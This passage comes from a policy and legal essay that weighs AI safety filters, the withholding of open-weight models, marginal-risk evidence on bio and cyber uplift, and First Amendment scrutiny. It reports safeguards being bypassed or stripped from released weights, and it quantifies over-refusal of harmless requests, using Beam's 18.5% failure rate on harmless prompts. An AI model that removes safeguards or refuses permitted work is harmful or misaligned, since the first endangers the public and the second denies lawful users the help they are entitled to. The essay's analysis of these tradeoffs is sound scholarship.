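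An appeal is most useful to a refused applicant, whose months of work may depend on the decision. It is much less useful to a student whose question about bacteria sets off a filter, because she will rephrase it or try another chatbot before anyone reviews her complaint. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, made a similar point about platforms in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argued that lawyers pay too much attention to individual posts, when the important decisions come earlier, as a company designs its rules and detection software and chooses which kinds of error to tolerate. An outsider would learn little about those choices from reviewing a handful of appeals.

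Her argument fits AI filters even better than it fits social media, because a classifier decides during the conversation and mostly without human involvement. Applying it would mean asking developers for error rates by subject and type of user, records of why they chose each filter's threshold, and independent audits. A company could then fix a filter that wrongly blocks half of all questions about vaccines, whereas a thousand successful appeals might leave the filter unchanged.

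#### Telling attackers where the fence is

Developers answer that openness helps the people they are trying to stop. Anthropic made this argument about its hidden limit in a statement that Willison quotes. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. A hidden one, it said, can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. If so, transparency may mean more mistaken blocks for users, at least at first. The worry about probing has some basis, since Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's visible cybersecurity safeguards within days of the launch.

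The argument for secrecy is stronger for the details of a filter than for the rule behind it. An attacker would gain a lot from seeing the classifier's training examples or the score at which it blocks a request, but almost nothing from reading that Fable restricts help with exploiting software flaws, because he would discover that with his first question. A company can publish the rule and show the rest to auditors in confidence. The Santa Clara Principles allow for this, since they let a platform withhold notice in cases such as spam and malware if its published policies say so.

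Anthropic needs to take a little more care when telling applicants why it refused them. If it tells an impostor that it could not confirm his employer, he knows what to forge next time. Telling a genuine firm that too much of its work is for intelligence agencies reveals much less. Anthropic could choose from a short list of standard reasons and show the evidence to a reviewer who did not make the original decision. This would help honest applicants without teaching dishonest ones much about how to get approved.

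A law requiring developers to give such reasons would again have to satisfy *Moody*. The Florida and Texas laws in that case also required platforms to explain their removals, and the Supreme Court said such a requirement is unlawful if it unduly burdens expression. One appeals court had thought that explaining millions of decisions a day was too much to require, while another said the platforms need only expand a complaints process they already had. A developer whose software already returns a reason with each refusal could hardly call the requirement a heavy burden. Few users would read an individually written explanation for every diverted question, and a law demanding one would be much easier to challenge.

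## Does withholding prevent enough harm to justify what is lost?

A government that restricts a model has to show, under either intermediate or strict scrutiny, that the restriction does some good. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), a dispute over cable television, the lead Supreme Court opinion said that the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will materially reduce them. A developer that voluntarily withholds a model doesn't have to prove this in court, but the same evidence bears on whether it chose well. Much of that evidence is new, and as of early 2024 few people had measured how much models help someone do dangerous things.

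### Marginal risk

If a search engine explains a dangerous procedure as well as a model does, banning the model does not stop people from learning it. The useful measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and information already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it.

The table applies those steps to a result from October 2026. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's list of its own findings, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

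| Step | Question | The browser example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Criminals attack people whose browsers lack the fix |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open-weight models? | Skilled attackers already study published fixes |
| 3. Existing defences | What stops it now? | Browsers update themselves |
| 4. Marginal risk | What does the open-weight model add? | Speed, a low price, and perhaps less need for skill |
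| 5. Ease of defence | Could new defences cope? | The browser's maker could deliver fixes sooner |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the estimate assume? | That criminals could repeat what researchers did |

The fifth step, delivering fixes sooner, matters most for free expression. It restricts nobody's speech, and it would protect users from attackers using any model, as well as from those who don't need one.

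Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They considered these six insufficient to show that open-weight models had added risk, but did not call them wrong. They tentatively judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users had already made vast numbers of them with open-weight models that can run on a phone. Few people would call this harm catastrophic, though it is the best documented from open weights.

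Judging releases by their marginal risk can miss risk that builds up across them. If each developer compares its model only with the strongest one already available, ten successive releases might each add little risk but together add a lot. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or catch dangers nobody has thought of.

### What the government found in 2024

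NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the President, concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It stated that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

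The agency also saw a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so they might prove a model dangerous only after its release. This problem is smaller now because officials and outside testers can examine the strongest closed models and expect open-weight models to do much the same some months later.

### What models add to biological misuse

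The NTIA's statement about weapons would be hard to defend today, at least for the work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts had also attempted four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with models outscored them on three.

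Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Answering questions correctly is also very different from making a pathogen.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the physical part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and let the rest also use leading models with the safety filters off. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

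Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the model may not have helped at all.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) makes the result less reassuring. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The trial had counted 56 participants with models as choosing correctly at one planning step, which they did entirely on a computer. Only 29 had chosen an approach that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Lack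 of practical skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it first seemed, though the trial would have to be repeated to learn how much smaller.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of such people.

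Even a large effect in a laboratory would not produce an equally large increase in attacks. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. This is a guess based on a hypothetical result, but doubling that likelihood would be a very serious harm.

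### What models add to cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, the evidence comes mainly from tests of the models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (summer 2026) describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

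On the short tasks, Z.ai's earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Meanwhile, two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

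The simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The tests show what a model can do, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals succeed with one. Still, Kapoor and colleagues were describing early 2024 when they judged that open-weight models added little risk here, and a government could reasonably tell a court that their judgment is out of date.

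### Whether safeguards survive release

At present, safeguards mostly don't last after a developer publishes a model's weights. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Filters, monitoring and bans on particular users all depend on the developer running the model. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models. If safeguards did last, a developer could publish the weights with the dangerous abilities blocked, and a ban on release would be hard to justify.

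But the fair comparison is with hosted models as they are, and their safeguards are imperfect too. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that used mostly hosted models from mid-2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Some filters have improved since, and a developer can keep improving the filter on a hosted model but not on copies that other people have downloaded.

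### How long withholding works

A developer that keeps its weights private can hold back a capability only until somebody else publishes a model that has it. Publication by others also ended the government's case against *The Progressive*. Estimates of the delay vary with the capability and the test:

- For cyber abilities, AISI put the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.
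- Epoch AI, using its own cyber index, put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The two measured differently, so this does not show that the gap has widened again.
- For general ability, Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January.

The gap may be longer than the last figure. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is almost twice as long as public tests indicate, because open-weight models do worse on tests whose questions are private. The post also says private tests may overstate the gap, because the people running them often use outside hosting companies that may run the models badly. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

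These estimates apply to the best closed models, so they overstate what a government would gain by stopping the release of an ordinary open-weight model. In November 2026 Reflection AI released Beam, which the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes as competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so an order blocking Beam would have barely delayed access to similar capabilities. The NTIA would answer that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another. That is good advice for a developer, but it would not help the government much in court, where it has to show that its order reduces the harm.

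#### An illustration: six months

Suppose a company builds a model that is far better than any other at finding flaws in software, and other developers match it with open-weight models in six months. Suppose also that important software contains 1,000 serious flaws the model could find, and that programmers can repair 100 a month with the model or 20 without it. All these numbers are invented.

| Decision | Flaws left when attackers first get the capability | What lawful users lose |
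|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 1,000 | Nothing |
| Withhold from everyone | 880 | The model, for six months |
| Give it to vetted defenders only | 400 | The model, for six months, except the defenders |
| Give it to vetted defenders and sell everyone else a version with flaw-finding blocked | 400, if the block holds | Flaw-finding, and some harmless requests refused by mistake |

Withholding the model from everyone spares potential victims six months of attacks, but it also deprives lawful users of the model for six months. A longer gap increases both effects, so it does not by itself make withholding more worthwhile. The gap leaves a lasting benefit only if defenders use it to make repairs. AISI describes it as time to prepare for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. A government that cuts those defenders off too, as the US order of June 2026 did at first, gives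 up most of that benefit while lawful users still bear the full loss.

A six-month delay helps less with biological threats than with software flaws, because nobody can fix human vulnerabilities that quickly. A government could still use the time to stockpile protective equipment or tighten checks on suppliers. If it does neither, the delay only postpones the danger.

### What lawful users lose

#### Refused requests

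Blocking an ability in a model that is otherwise available inevitably blocks some harmless requests. By Reflection AI's own measurements, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but also fails to comply with 18.5% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts in such tests usually resemble harmful ones, so this failure rate is more relevant to a nurse who asks about overdoses or a student who asks how a virus spreads than to someone who wants help with a cover letter.

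The answer depends heavily on what share of the people asking mean harm. Suppose one in a hundred requests on a sensitive subject comes from someone who does. Out of 10,000 requests, a model with Beam's error rates would turn away about 89 of the 100 harmful ones and fail to help with about 1,830 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or roughly 20 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. Failing to help 20 students may be justified if it stops a poisoner, but not if it only keeps one person from reading what he could have found in a library.

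Developers can probably do better than that. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested six configurations of safeguards for biology assistants and recorded, among other things, how often they interfered with legitimate questions. Two of the six met the study's standard. But the study did not measure whether any of them made a biological attack less likely. Refusal rates don't measure this either, because someone whose request is refused may not give up.

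#### Defenders' access

After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, wrote an open letter that is the best-known complaint about lost access. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the experts argued that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers, and that other leading models also had the problem Amazon's researchers had reported. More than 40 people had signed by that Sunday, and SC Media later counted over 100.

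The letter's signers also asked for a different process, in which officials would consult industry and academics, make rules democratically, enforce them openly and give companies time to fix problems (Defense One, 2026).

The number and experience of the signers give the letter weight, but it contains opinion rather than measurement, and some signers run security companies that benefit from strong tools. The signers also partly weaken their case by describing Fable 5's protections as "so aggressive as to be the source of humor" on launch day. If the filters blocked that much security work, defenders lost less when Fable became unavailable than the letter suggests, and probably less than they lost from the withdrawal of Mythos 5. The signers' best answer is that ordinary programmers could still use Fable to find and fix flaws in their own code.

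Defenders also use open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the download site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems could stop millions more attacks. Another expert in the article, Papadatos, calls that overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but their slowness is also a reason to doubt how much they would achieve in six months of preparation.

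#### Research

Kapoor and colleagues describe three ways closed models hold back science. Researchers need the weights for several kinds of work on interpretability, security and safety. Companies regularly retire hosted models, and nobody can then repeat experiments that used them. Safety measures can also spoil legitimate studies. One team simulated how people behave online, including abusive posts that most closed models would have suppressed.

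Publishing weights does not solve all of this, because a researcher who wants to know where a model's biases come from also needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private. Many projects could use an older open-weight model and lose little. The loss is greatest for people who study dangerous abilities, because those abilities appear first in the strongest models. AISI notes that some of its own safety research requires access to weights. These are good reasons to expect withholding weights to hinder research, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

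### The same evidence under two tests

Suppose Congress banned anyone from posting the weights of a model that can break into defended networks or guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the First Amendment covers the weights, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the hacking part of the ban and strict scrutiny to the pathogen part.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government may rely on a reasonable forecast. When the cable dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1997, the justices upheld the rule 5–4, largely because substantial evidence supported Congress's prediction. Strict scrutiny requires stronger evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children with studies that linked the games to aggression. The Court found that the studies did not prove that the games caused aggression,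 and said that the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

| Evidence | Network attacks, intermediate scrutiny | Pathogens, strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of what models add | Tests by AISI and Epoch AI probably show a real danger | Strong results at a computer, but no significant effect in the laboratory |
| Safeguards that users can remove | Help to justify treating weights more strictly than hosted access | The government's best reason why a milder rule would fail |
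| A gap of some months | Probably enough, if defenders use the time | Enough only if the government can show what the delay achieves |
| Lawful uses lost | Matter if the ban reaches substantially more than it needs to | Could sink the ban if an exception for vetted researchers would work as well |

The ban on network attacks looks defensible on this evidence, at least for a model much more capable than any that people can already download. The pathogen ban is harder to defend. A challenger would cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and argue that the best experiment available found no significant effect. The government would use the later analysis of the models' mistakes to argue that newer models would probably have done better, but that kind of inference failed in *Brown*. A new trial with current models could settle the point either way.

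The government has two advantages that California lacked. A pandemic is far worse than aggression in children, and in *Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court let the government rely on informed predictions. A judge who followed that case might uphold the pathogen ban on the present evidence.

Either part of the ban would be easier to defend if it lapsed automatically for any capability that people could already get from a downloadable model. The government would give up very little, since the ban would no longer keep that capability from anyone.
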